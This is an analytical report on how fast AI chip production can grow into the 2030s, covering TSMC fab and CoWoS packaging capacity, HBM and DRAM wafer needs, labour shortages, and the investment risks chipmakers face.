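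A shift towards America would slow expansion somewhat. Semiconductor Digest reports that a fab takes 38 months to build in America, compared with about 20 for a very large one in Taiwan, and that construction costs about twice as much. Equipment costs much the same everywhere, so Exyte estimates that a complete fab costs only about 20% more in the West. The 18-month delay matters more than the added cost to buyers who urgently need chips.

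### Why growth in a new process overstates total growth

TSMC's target of 70% annual growth to 2028 is much higher than any of the forecasts of slowing growth, but it covers only 2 nm and A16. These are its newest lines, which began volume production at the end of 2025. TSMC expects its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027.

Growth of 70% at 2 nm would raise TSMC's total capacity at 2, 3 and 5 nm by roughly 15%, or by about 35% if 3 nm and 5 nm together also grow by 25%. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, cites Taiwanese press reports that TSMC will be able to make 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nm and 180,000 at 3 nm by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 175,000 a month at 5 nm in 2025. If conversions to 3 nm leave 150,000 of those, the total is 420,000 wafers a month, and 70% growth at 2 nm adds 63,000.

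Converting 5 nm lines also inflates growth in 3 nm capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC can reuse 85% to 90% of the tools, so converting a line is quick and fairly cheap, but the gain ends when TSMC has no more 5 nm lines to spare.

### What the plans amount to in gigawatts

정 reports that TSMC's capacity will rise to 110,000 wafers a month at 2 nm and 210,000 at 3 nm by the middle of 2027. Combined capacity would grow from 270,000 to 320,000 wafers a month in half a year, an annualized rate of about 40%. Part of that increase comes from converted 5 nm lines.

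At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, and treating a 2 nm wafer like a 3 nm one, this capacity would be enough for

*320,000 × 12 / 55,000 ≈ 70 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year*

Phones, PCs and ordinary processors will use some of those wafers. If AI accelerators got 60%, that would be enough for about 42 gigawatts of accelerators a year. This is a yearly rate from mid-2027, so output over the whole of 2027 will be lower.

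Producing 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030, the most Patel thinks EUV tools would allow, would take about 920,000 wafers a month. To reach that by the end of 2030, capacity at 3 nm and below would have to grow by 35% a year from 320,000 wafers a month. Growth of 20% a year would give about 600,000 wafers a month, enough for 132 gigawatts if AI used them all. On this comparison, fabs could limit logic output before the tools do. TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, as one would expect if it plans its fabs around the tools it can get.

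### How many fabs growth after 2030 would take

TSMC's first 3 nm lines reportedly had capacity for about 60,000 wafers a month across two or three phases, so the table assumes about 25,000 per phase. It starts from 600,000 wafers a month at the end of 2030 and shows how many new phases TSMC would have to fill each year. These figures are illustrative, and bigger phases or further conversions would reduce the number of new phases needed.

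| Growth in capacity per year | Phases needed in 2031 | Phases needed in 2035 | Wafers per month, end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 970,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 1,490,000 |
| 30% | 7 | 21 | 2,230,000 |

If TSMC instead filled five phases every year, capacity would grow by 21% in 2031 but by only 11% in 2035, and by about 15% a year on average. The nine phases a year it is building now include conversions and fabs for older processes, so not all of them are comparable to these five. If TSMC kept building at today's pace, its capacity could therefore grow by a percentage in the high teens or somewhat above for a few years, after which the percentage would fall. To keep growing at 20% a year, it would have to double the number of new phases every four years, or triple it to keep growing at 30%.

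Each new process also has to be ready when its fabs are. A14, the successor to the 2 nm family, is due to enter volume production in 2028, and two variants are due in 2029. High-NA lithography is due to follow from 2030. Wei expects A14 to become a larger process than 2 nm. The A14 fabs, which TSMC has already started to prepare, will provide much of the new capacity in the early 2030s.

### Samsung, Intel and possible newcomers

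Samsung and Intel could add capacity that TSMC does not, but they start from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that all manufacturers other than TSMC together make only 5% to 15% of wafers at 5 nm and below. If they had 10% of capacity and expanded by 40% a year while TSMC expanded by 20%, total capacity would grow by 22% in the first year. They would have to keep growing that fast for several years to change the overall rate much.

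Intel's main leading-edge plant is Fab 52 in Arizona, which uses 18A, the company's rival to TSMC's 2 nm process. Tom's Hardware puts the plant's capacity at about 40,000 wafers a month at full production. At Patel's rate, that would supply almost 9 gigawatts of chips a year. Intel has also pledged to build or expand fabs in Ohio, New Mexico and Oregon, with billions of dollars in federal support and an $8.9 billion government investment in its shares.

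All three companies have fallen behind schedule on fabs in the United States. Intel pushed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, according to TrendForce, and *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) still described it as a planned factory in September 2026. Samsung delayed its Texas plant to 2025, and TSMC's first Arizona fab ran a year late.

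Samsung can fund expansion from its large memory profits, and it has signed chip deals with Tesla. Money alone would not bring it AI customers quickly. Wei says a chip designer needs about five years to choose a manufacturing partner, make test chips, prepare capacity and ramp up production. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC, but designers do have to adapt a chip to each manufacturer's process. TSMC's shortage gives AI companies a reason to turn to Samsung or Intel, but by Wei's estimate, a company that wants large volumes from either in 2031 would have to start now.

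Newcomers are a less certain source of supply. Elon Musk's Terafab is meant to make chips for Tesla's cars, SpaceX's spacecraft and humanoid robots, according to Focus Taiwan. If construction began in 2026, Wei's lead times would put first production in 2028 or 2029 and full output between 2029 and 2031. TSMC has been discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity on condition that TSMC runs the fab, which would get around the project's lack of manufacturing experience. Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter 2 nm production, wants to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches of 25. Its customers would get chips sooner, but it would use each tool less efficiently, a drawback while tools are scarce. China has built fabs quickly, opening 95 in the 2010s in an average of 675 days each, but foreign companies owned most of the advanced ones, and China's own chipmakers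 lack EUV tools.

### Whether skilled workers will run short first

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt named skilled labour, rather than buildings or machines, as the bottleneck for chip manufacturing over the next decade. They thought production was unlikely to bring the world's cumulative capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by 2034, but considered a significant expansion from current levels plausible.

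Their limit is very loose if cumulative capacity means every operation that the world's AI chips could have performed by then. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year of continuous use. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could therefore do about 6 × 10²⁹ a year. If that stock grew 2.6-fold every year, the rate Epoch AI measured recently, it could perform a total of nearly 4 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, less than a two-hundredth of the 10³⁶ limit. Reaching the limit would take more than fivefold growth every year. Counting less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, would narrow the gap but not close it. A forecaster could therefore accept the limit, which rules out only much faster growth, and still expect chip production to compound at its recent rate.

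Karsten and Koslosky, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the shortage in more detail, but only for the United States. The American chip industry was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, more than half of them engineers, and employed about 345,000 people in 2023. Forecasts of the extra workers it will need by the early 2030s range from 70,000 to 120,000, an increase of 20% to 35% over most of a decade. That is about 2% to 3% a year, which seems possible for a rich country.

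Technicians are easier to train than engineers. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course that colleges near Phoenix created with Intel and TSMC, though many of those surveyed afterwards were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. Engineers new to the industry need one to two years of extra training. Employers and officials at a discussion the centre held in 2025 worried most about the supply of people with advanced degrees. That supply depends heavily on immigration rules, because international students were about six in ten of those who graduated with advanced degrees in chip-related fields in 2024.

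Fab projects in Arizona and Ohio reportedly ran late and over budget for lack of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. Karsten and Koslosky warn that these crews may scatter when the current building boom ends, leaving the next round of projects with the same shortage. This favours steady building in the 2030s, because a chipmaker that pauses for two years may lose its crews and then need longer to return to its earlier pace.

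Worker shortages in the United States are weak evidence of a worldwide limit, since most of TSMC's new plants are in Taiwan. TSMC's 20 plants in Tainan have created about 11,300 direct jobs, according to Evertiq, or fewer than 600 each. Opening ten more such plants a year would require fewer than 6,000 new workers a year to run them.

Experienced process engineers are harder to add, because they learn largely by bringing earlier fabs into production. To spread their knowledge further, TSMC is starting 2 nm production in five fab phases within the first year, with shared recipes and settings, so that an improvement found in one can be used in the others right away. The company says it moved the 2 nm process from one fab to another 20% faster than it had moved 3 nm. Starting five phases at once also produces more data on defects than starting one, which may help engineers find problems sooner.

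Labour shortages therefore look more likely to slow particular projects, especially American ones, than to hold worldwide growth below what ASML's tools allow. They would matter more at the upper end of the forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* suggests that an order for about ten million AI chips would require new fabs, while an order for about a billion would require the world to educate more engineers and technicians and expand its construction firms. Growth of 30% a year would bring TSMC closer to requiring that kind of expansion, because by 2035 it would need enough crews and engineers to open about 21 phases in a single year.

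## How fast packaging and high-bandwidth memory can grow

More logic wafers lead to more accelerators only if packaging plants and memory makers keep up. Packaging is easier to expand than memory, which, like logic, needs fabs, EUV tools and years of construction.

### How CoWoS joins the dies

Tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps connect the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer's wiring. TSMC heats the assembly to melt the solder, then fills the gaps with resin. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can bend and break some of the connections. 黃 (2026) reports in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* that a package goes through three rounds of heating.

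TSMC's largest packages have grown to 5.5 times the area of a reticle, the largest field a lithography machine can expose at once. About 98% to 99% of these packages work, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

An interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's transistors, so packaging lines need no EUV tools. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, compared with 12 to 18 months for fab tools. TSMC can also reuse old buildings. Its converted LCD factory in Tainan should exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *TSMC Is Now Pushing to Solve One of the Biggest Constraints* (Zuhair) reports that the company also plans to convert some of its older chip fabs.

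### Packaging capacity up to 2028

TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply it by about 19. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Chen cites industry talk of at least 200,000 in 2027, and 정 reports that TSMC is considering 260,000 by the end of 2028. The last two figures are rumours, but with the earlier count for 2025 they suggest the following path.

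| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 66,000 | – |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 97% |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 54% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 30% |

TSMC would add packaging capacity of between 60,000 and 70,000 wafers a month each year, so percentage growth would fall quickly. If it kept adding 65,000 wafers a month each year, capacity would reach 390,000 wafers a month at the end of 2030 and grow by 17% in 2031, similar to the growth expected in EUV tools and logic fabs. TSMC might be able to grow faster, since it plans its packaging lines around the wafers it expects to have.

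Wafer counts convert roughly into gigawatts. 黃 estimates that CoWoS uses about 45% of a round wafer's area, because rectangular packages leave gaps at the edge. At that rate, a wafer yields between six and seven packages of 5.5 reticles. A gigawatt takes about 350,000 Rubin GPUs, so 260,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 60 gigawatts a year. This estimate is low because it assumes TSMC's biggest package, and Rubin's is no larger. Packaging companies that work with TSMC may add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month as early as 2026, according to TrendForce.

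TSMC is also preparing sites for the 2030s. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, report that TSMC's 90-hectare site in Chiayi has one packaging plant in production and another nearly ready. A second phase will add two more plants, and the local government expects to complete the site's infrastructure by 2031. TSMC also plans to begin packaging in Arizona, by 2029 according to TrendForce or by 2030 according to Zuhair.

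### Square panels and rival methods

TSMC plans to keep making packages larger, with a 14-reticle package holding 20 HBM stacks in 2028 and a larger one holding 24 stacks in 2029 (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Only three 14-reticle packages measuring 100 by 120 millimetres would fit on a round wafer.

TSMC plans to build packages on square panels, a method it calls CoPoS. The first panels will measure 310 millimetres a side. They have only about a third more area than a wafer, but each could hold six of those 100 by 120 millimetre packages. 黃 expects panels to raise the share of area used to over 80% and cut costs by about 10%. Later panels could have four to seven times the area of a wafer.

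TrendForce expects pilot production of CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate) packaging in mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029, starting with Nvidia's Feynman chips. Tom's Hardware places CoPoS in the 2030s. Even on the later date, panels could contribute much of the growth in packaging during that decade.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the base instead of through one large interposer. Intel says its EMIB-T version will exceed 12 reticles by 2028. Chang and Chao cite reports that about 90% of EMIB-T packages work, compared with more than 98% for TSMC's largest type. Because the memory in a failed package is usually lost too, a designer would get about 9% more accelerators from the same HBM by using TSMC.

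This gap matters less if TSMC has no capacity to offer. When investors asked C.C. Wei about Intel's method in July 2026, he said CoWoS was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). 黃 estimates that a designer needs two to three years to test a rival's packaging and move production to it. A customer that started in 2028 could therefore be using it at scale by 2031.

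### Whether packaging could limit output after 2030

After 2030, packaging will probably limit accelerator output in some years, but it is unlikely to do so for long. By August 2026, Jun He, TSMC's head of packaging, said the company was getting "very close" to meeting demand. TrendForce reported in June that analysts expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. Packaging lines take less time to equip than fabs, so TSMC can respond to a shortage within a year or two.

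Buyers can also afford to pay for the expansion. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up about 15% of the cost of an accelerator's main components in late 2025. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase in the price of its CoWoS packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which would add only about 3% to the components' total cost.

Supplying 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would take at most about 870,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than three times the rumoured 2028 capacity of 260,000. TSMC and its partners could reach that level by the end of 2035 if capacity grew 19% a year, or by 2032 if it grew 35% a year. Even 35% is well below the recent growth rate, though the growth would start from a much larger base. Using panels would reduce the number of new lines needed.

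The base under the package could run short first. Manufacturers build it from layers of an insulating film called ABF, and larger packages need larger bases. He named ABF bases and memory as the industry's next bottlenecks and expected the bases to be scarce for the next few years. But the factories that make them do not depend on EUV tools, so a shortage lasting through the 2030s seems unlikely.

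### Why HBM takes so many wafers

To make HBM, memory makers build DRAM dies with thousands of vertical holes and fill the holes with metal. They grind the wafers thin, test and cut out the dies, and stack them on a base die that manages the connection to the processor. An HBM4 stack exchanges 2,048 bits with the processor at a time, whereas ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the processor's edge exchanges 64 or 128.

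HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, because its vertical wires and extra circuits occupy space that could have stored data, and because one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer were attached successfully 99% of the time, about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, but only about 85% of 16-layer stacks.

Designers accept this tradeoff because they need bandwidth more than capacity. By Patel's figures, a wafer of HBM4 still delivers roughly five to seven times as much bandwidth as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, if both supply the same number of gigabytes.

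Memory makers used to meet growing demand by fitting more bits on each wafer. But *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, finds that improvements in density have stalled over the past decade. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. As the capacitor shrinks, it holds less charge, which makes the bit harder to read before the charge leaks away. Manufacturers have compensated by making capacitors taller and narrower, but these are getting harder to build.

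### Why each generation carries more memory

While a language model runs, memory has to hold its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and its cache, a store of intermediate results for the text it is working on. The cache grows as people give models longer documents and longer tasks, and as each chip serves more users at once. Faster processors also need more bandwidth to avoid waiting for this data.

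TSMC's plans for packages with 20 and 24 memory stacks suggest that memory per package will keep rising. These stack counts overstate the growth in memory relative to logic, though, because the 20-stack package also holds about ten large compute dies, compared with two in Rubin. Memory per gigawatt of chips is therefore more useful for wafer forecasts than memory per package.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the total component cost of accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. It estimated the cost of the memory, logic, packaging and other parts in each accelerator, then multiplied by the number of chips made each quarter. Allowing for uncertainty in HBM's cost alone, the ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%. The ranges would overlap if all the costs were wrong in the least favourable direction, but it is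 still by far most likely that HBM's share rose.

Total spending on these components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. This growth in spending reflects both higher prices and larger quantities.

High memory prices matter more to buyers than high EUV tool prices do. Patel estimates that about 30% of the largest technology companies' 2026 capital spending goes to memory, including the profit that companies such as Nvidia add when they resell it. If the whole amount doubled, the same data centres would cost nearly a third more.

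### When new memory fabs will open

Memory makers are expanding existing sites until new fabs open, and Patel notes that Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chip. A logic or flash-storage fab cannot switch to DRAM quickly because each type of fab uses a different mix of tools.

Around the start of 2026, SK hynix planned to open the first fab of a new complex in Yongin, South Korea, in 2027. Samsung planned to start its fifth line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027, followed by a second Idaho fab by the end of 2028 and one in New York in 2030. If memory fabs take one to two years to ramp up, as TSMC's do, these will reach full output between about 2028 and 2032. They will determine much of the supply at the start of the 2030s, but supply in 2035 depends mostly on fabs that companies have not yet approved.

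SK hynix could afford to build faster. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was about $62 billion. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and their EUV tools.

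### How long executives expect the shortage to last

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that the memory shortage would be worst in 2027 and last until at least 2030 (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company repeated that the shortage could persist through 2030. Samsung also expects shortages for years, partly because new capacity takes longer to add as manufacturing becomes more complex (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

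*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' concern that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. By late October, SK hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, even after a sharp one-day rise. Memory makers profit when customers believe that a shortage will last, so their predictions of when it will end deserve some caution. Still, SK hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, which suggests that its customers share at least part of its outlook.

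None of these dates is a forecast of production, because a shortage can continue while output grows by 30% a year if demand grows faster. A glut can also appear with hardly any growth in output if orders fall. Counting wafers is more useful for judging how many accelerators memory could support.

### The memory needed for 200 gigawatts

Patel's ceiling for 2030, which assumes that every EUV tool serves AI, is 200 gigawatts of chips a year. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, this would require

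*200 × 170,000 = 34 million DRAM wafers a year, or about 2.8 million a month*

World DRAM capacity in 2026 is roughly 2 million wafers a month, counting Chinese makers. This round figure fits the other estimates fairly well. In early 2026, Patel estimated that AI capacity was growing by 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. At his rate of wafers per gigawatt, that takes 280,000 to 425,000 wafers a month, or 14% to 21% of the total. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM uses about a quarter.

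So 200 gigawatts would take about 40% more DRAM wafers than the world now makes, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers will need DRAM too. The table shows the total capacity needed for each share that goes to AI, and how fast capacity would have to grow from 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026.

| AI's share of DRAM wafers | Total needed per month | Yearly growth to get there by end of 2030 | Yearly growth to get there by end of 2035 |
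|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 million | 30% | 12% |
| 75% | 3.8 million | 17% | 7% |
| 100% | 2.8 million | 9% | 4% |

At a share of 75%, memory makers would have to add 1.8 million wafers a month, the output of 18 fabs making 100,000 each. To do so by the end of 2030, they would have to fill four or five such fabs every year. If they had until 2035, two a year would be enough.

The plans of SK hynix, Samsung and Micron fall short of the faster schedule. If their five new fabs eventually make 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month each, world capacity would reach 2.5 to 3 million wafers a month. With 60% of that going to AI, there would be enough memory for about 105 to 125 gigawatts of AI chips a year in the early 2030s. Memory could therefore keep AI chip output well below Patel's ceiling, even if ASML delivered every tool he expects.

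The supply of EUV tools also directly limits memory production. By Patel's figures, memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Memory makers that wanted to expand faster than TSMC would have to compete with it for tools.

Sources disagree on AI's present share of DRAM. CNAS writes that AI accounts for the majority of demand, while Patel said two months earlier that consumer devices still took more than half. One source may be counting all data centre memory as AI, or one may be measuring spending and the other bits. If AI's share is still below half, more DRAM remains that could shift to AI. Patel expects yearly smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, mostly because people will buy fewer cheap phones. Cheap phones contain little memory, so the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller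 percentage than sales. CNAS cites analysts who expect sales to fall by only 13% in 2026.

### Getting more from each wafer

To save scarce wafers, manufacturers have to fit more bits on each HBM die rather than add layers to the stack. A 16-layer stack puts more memory beside the processor than a 12-layer one, but it needs a third more dies, and more of the stacks are likely to fail.

Patel says that all the memory makers plan to increase DRAM density in two steps. The first is to shrink the cell from 6F² to 4F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. If F stayed the same, the same area could hold up to 50% more cells. The second is to stack cells vertically, known as 3D DRAM, which Patel considers very likely. Fabs may lose output while they install the new deposition and etching tools that 3D DRAM requires.

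A 50% gain in density would offset a 50% increase in memory per gigawatt. If memory per gigawatt rose that much and density stayed the same, 200 gigawatts would need 4.3 million wafers a month instead of 2.8 million.

Customers might tolerate slower chips that use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM for tasks that take hours, but Patel doubts it. He estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at about half the speed, yet the company offers no slow version because customers do not want one. Their preferences could change if memory stayed expensive for a decade. A smaller change is to keep the most urgent data in HBM and move the rest of the cache to cheaper memory, which chip operators already do to some extent. Chip designers could also put more fast memory on the processor, but it would take up area on leading-edge logic chips.

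Chinese memory makers could help indirectly. The largest, CXMT, cannot buy EUV tools, and American AI companies are unlikely to depend on it for HBM, but it can make ordinary DRAM for phones and PCs. That would let Samsung, SK hynix and Micron use more of their own wafers for AI. If CXMT got 20% fewer bits from each wafer than those three companies, 100,000 of its wafers a month would free 80,000 of theirs. This would help only if phone and PC makers outside China were willing and legally able to buy from CXMT, or if Chinese buyers switched from Korean and American memory.

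### Whether memory can keep pace with logic after 2030

AI's supply of DRAM can grow faster than world DRAM capacity if AI's share of that capacity rises. Suppose total capacity grows by 8% a year, from 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 4 million at the end of 2035. If AI's share rises from 25% to 75%, its supply increases sixfold, from 500,000 wafers a month to 3 million, or by 22% a year. That is within the 15% to 25% that EUV tools seem likely to allow. At Patel's rate, 3 million wafers a month would be enough for about 210 gigawatts a year.

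Other users would have a third fewer wafers than today, but smaller cells would put 50% more bits on each wafer, so they would get the same number of bits. This would be difficult for makers of phones and PCs, which have used more memory over time, but they could continue production.

When memory makers shift wafers to AI therefore matters as much as how many new fabs they build. If AI's share of DRAM wafers reached 75% by 2030 instead, there would be enough memory for about 145 gigawatts that year. Growth in its wafer supply would then drop to 8% a year. To sustain 20%, memory makers would have to add more than 500,000 wafers a month in 2031 alone, the output of at least five fabs making 100,000 each.

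## Whether chipmakers will keep investing

EUV tools, fabs and memory plants may allow chip output to grow by 15% to 25% a year in the early 2030s, but only if chipmakers pay for them years before they can sell the chips. A fab takes three to five years to reach full output. If demand grows by 50% a year, a chipmaker that starts building a fab today has to plan for 3.4 times today's demand (1.5³) if the fab takes three years, and 7.6 times (1.5⁵) if it takes five. If demand stops growing just after construction begins, the chipmaker will have 3.4 or 7.6 times the capacity its customers need.

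An expansion plan can fail even if demand keeps growing. A chipmaker that expects demand to grow by 50% a year will build for 7.6 times today's demand in five years. If demand grows by only 20% a year, it reaches 2.5 times today's level, and the chipmaker has about three times the capacity it can use. Chipmakers risk less relative to their size as the industry's growth slows, because one that expects 20% growth only has to build for 2.5 times today's demand over five years.

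Chipmakers risk much less by building too little than by building too much, because prices rise in a shortage and companies with capacity earn more on every chip. SK hynix kept about 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (SK hynix, 2026). A company with such margins has little reason to hurry to expand unless it fears that Samsung or Micron will build first.

### Busts in memory and after the pandemic

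Memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity. High prices lead them all to build at once, the new fabs open at about the same time several years later, and prices collapse. According to CNAS, these busts bankrupted one company after another, and the industry has shrunk from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

The Covid pandemic caused a similar cycle across the whole chip industry. Carmakers and electronics companies cancelled orders early in the pandemic, then found that chipmakers had given the capacity to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Customers responded by ordering more than they needed. A buyer that needs 100 chips might order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel one order when the other arrives, so the suppliers together see demand for 200. Chipmakers expanded to meet these inflated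 orders and were left with idle capacity and large losses.

Chipmakers then cut investment just as AI demand took off. CNAS found that TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on plants and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The lower spending helped cause the 2026 shortage. The mistake was hard to see because TSMC's 3 nm lines were still running at only about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year they were running at close to 100%, and sometimes above it because TSMC delayed maintenance.

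TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". As a hedge, TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

TSMC's 2026 capital spending budget of $60 billion to $64 billion is about twice its yearly average over the previous five years. In October the company raised its sales forecast but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, as 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, so some of the spending may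 slip into 2027.

TSMC told investors that it was too early to give figures for later years. According to 张, analysts on average expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. In October Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for 2028 to $98 billion. The bank's forecasts imply growth of about 37% in 2027 but only 15% in 2028.

TSMC could afford to spend more. At the end of September its cash exceeded its debt by almost 3 trillion Taiwan dollars, or about $94 billion, enough for a year and a half of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Its board releases money in instalments, such as the $29.4 billion reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026), so the company can slow its spending if orders weaken.

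SK hynix has even more money to spare. In August its board approved about 54 trillion won for two new fabs, one in Yongin and one in Cheongju (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, nearly twice the cost of both fabs (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), so a lack of cash is not limiting its investment.

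SK hynix intends to speed up its expansion. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend 1,100 trillion won at three Korean sites over the coming decades. SK hynix also told investors that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). But it warned that more investment and fabs do not necessarily mean more supply, because HBM is taking a growing share of production.

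SK hynix can reduce the risk of investing. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that it will put up the shells of its new fabs early, open their cleanrooms in stages, and install tools only as demand requires. The company therefore doesn't commit most of a fab's cost until it orders the tools. If a finished shell cuts the time needed to add capacity from four years to two, a chipmaker whose demand grows 50% a year has to plan for 2.25 times today's demand instead of about five times.

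This approach makes a quick expansion in the early 2030s more likely but makes announcements less informative, because a fab that opens in 2029 may be mostly empty in 2031.

### Who bears the loss if demand falls

Chipmakers are also trying to find out which orders reflect real demand. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC plans future capacity with its customers and its customers' customers (Chen (2026), in *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*). This makes double ordering easier to spot. If two chip designers each order wafers for the same data centre, TSMC can ask the cloud company how many data centres it is building.

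SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. The contracts usually last five years, and some customers have asked for longer ones. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to guarantee that they will place the orders they have planned, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but this includes sales that are still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026). The company also says that customers want more than twice what it can supply. Some of that demand may be double ordering, as happened after the pandemic, although a deposit makes each extra order expensive.

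Other promises are less firm. A South Korean presidential adviser announced in July that SK hynix would supply American companies with $750 billion of memory over the long term and Samsung with $200 billion (AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership* (2026)). A partnership between Nvidia and SK hynix's parent group, valued at over $500 billion, is based on letters of intent, according to Chen's *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* (2026). Such letters usually leave both sides free to withdraw.

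Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes industry talk of the opposite arrangement, in which Samsung and SK hynix would give financial support to their AI customers. The table shows how each arrangement would probably divide the losses, though contract terms vary.

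| Arrangement | If the customer no longer needs the chips | If the customer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Order that can be cancelled | Chipmaker has an idle line | Chipmaker has an idle line |
| Order that cannot be cancelled | Customer pays for chips it may not be able to use | Chipmaker loses whatever is unpaid |
| Long-term contract with a deposit | Customer loses its deposit or keeps buying | Chipmaker keeps the deposit and loses the remaining sales |
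| Customer pays for the production line | Customer loses what it spent on the line | Chipmaker has an idle line but did not pay for it |
| Chipmaker finances the customer | Chipmaker loses sales but can still collect its loan | Chipmaker loses both the sales and the loan |

A chipmaker is best protected when a customer pays for the production line, but the extra capacity would still exist after a bust and would push down the price of everything else the chipmaker sells. That may be why a company with plenty of cash is in no hurry to accept such offers.

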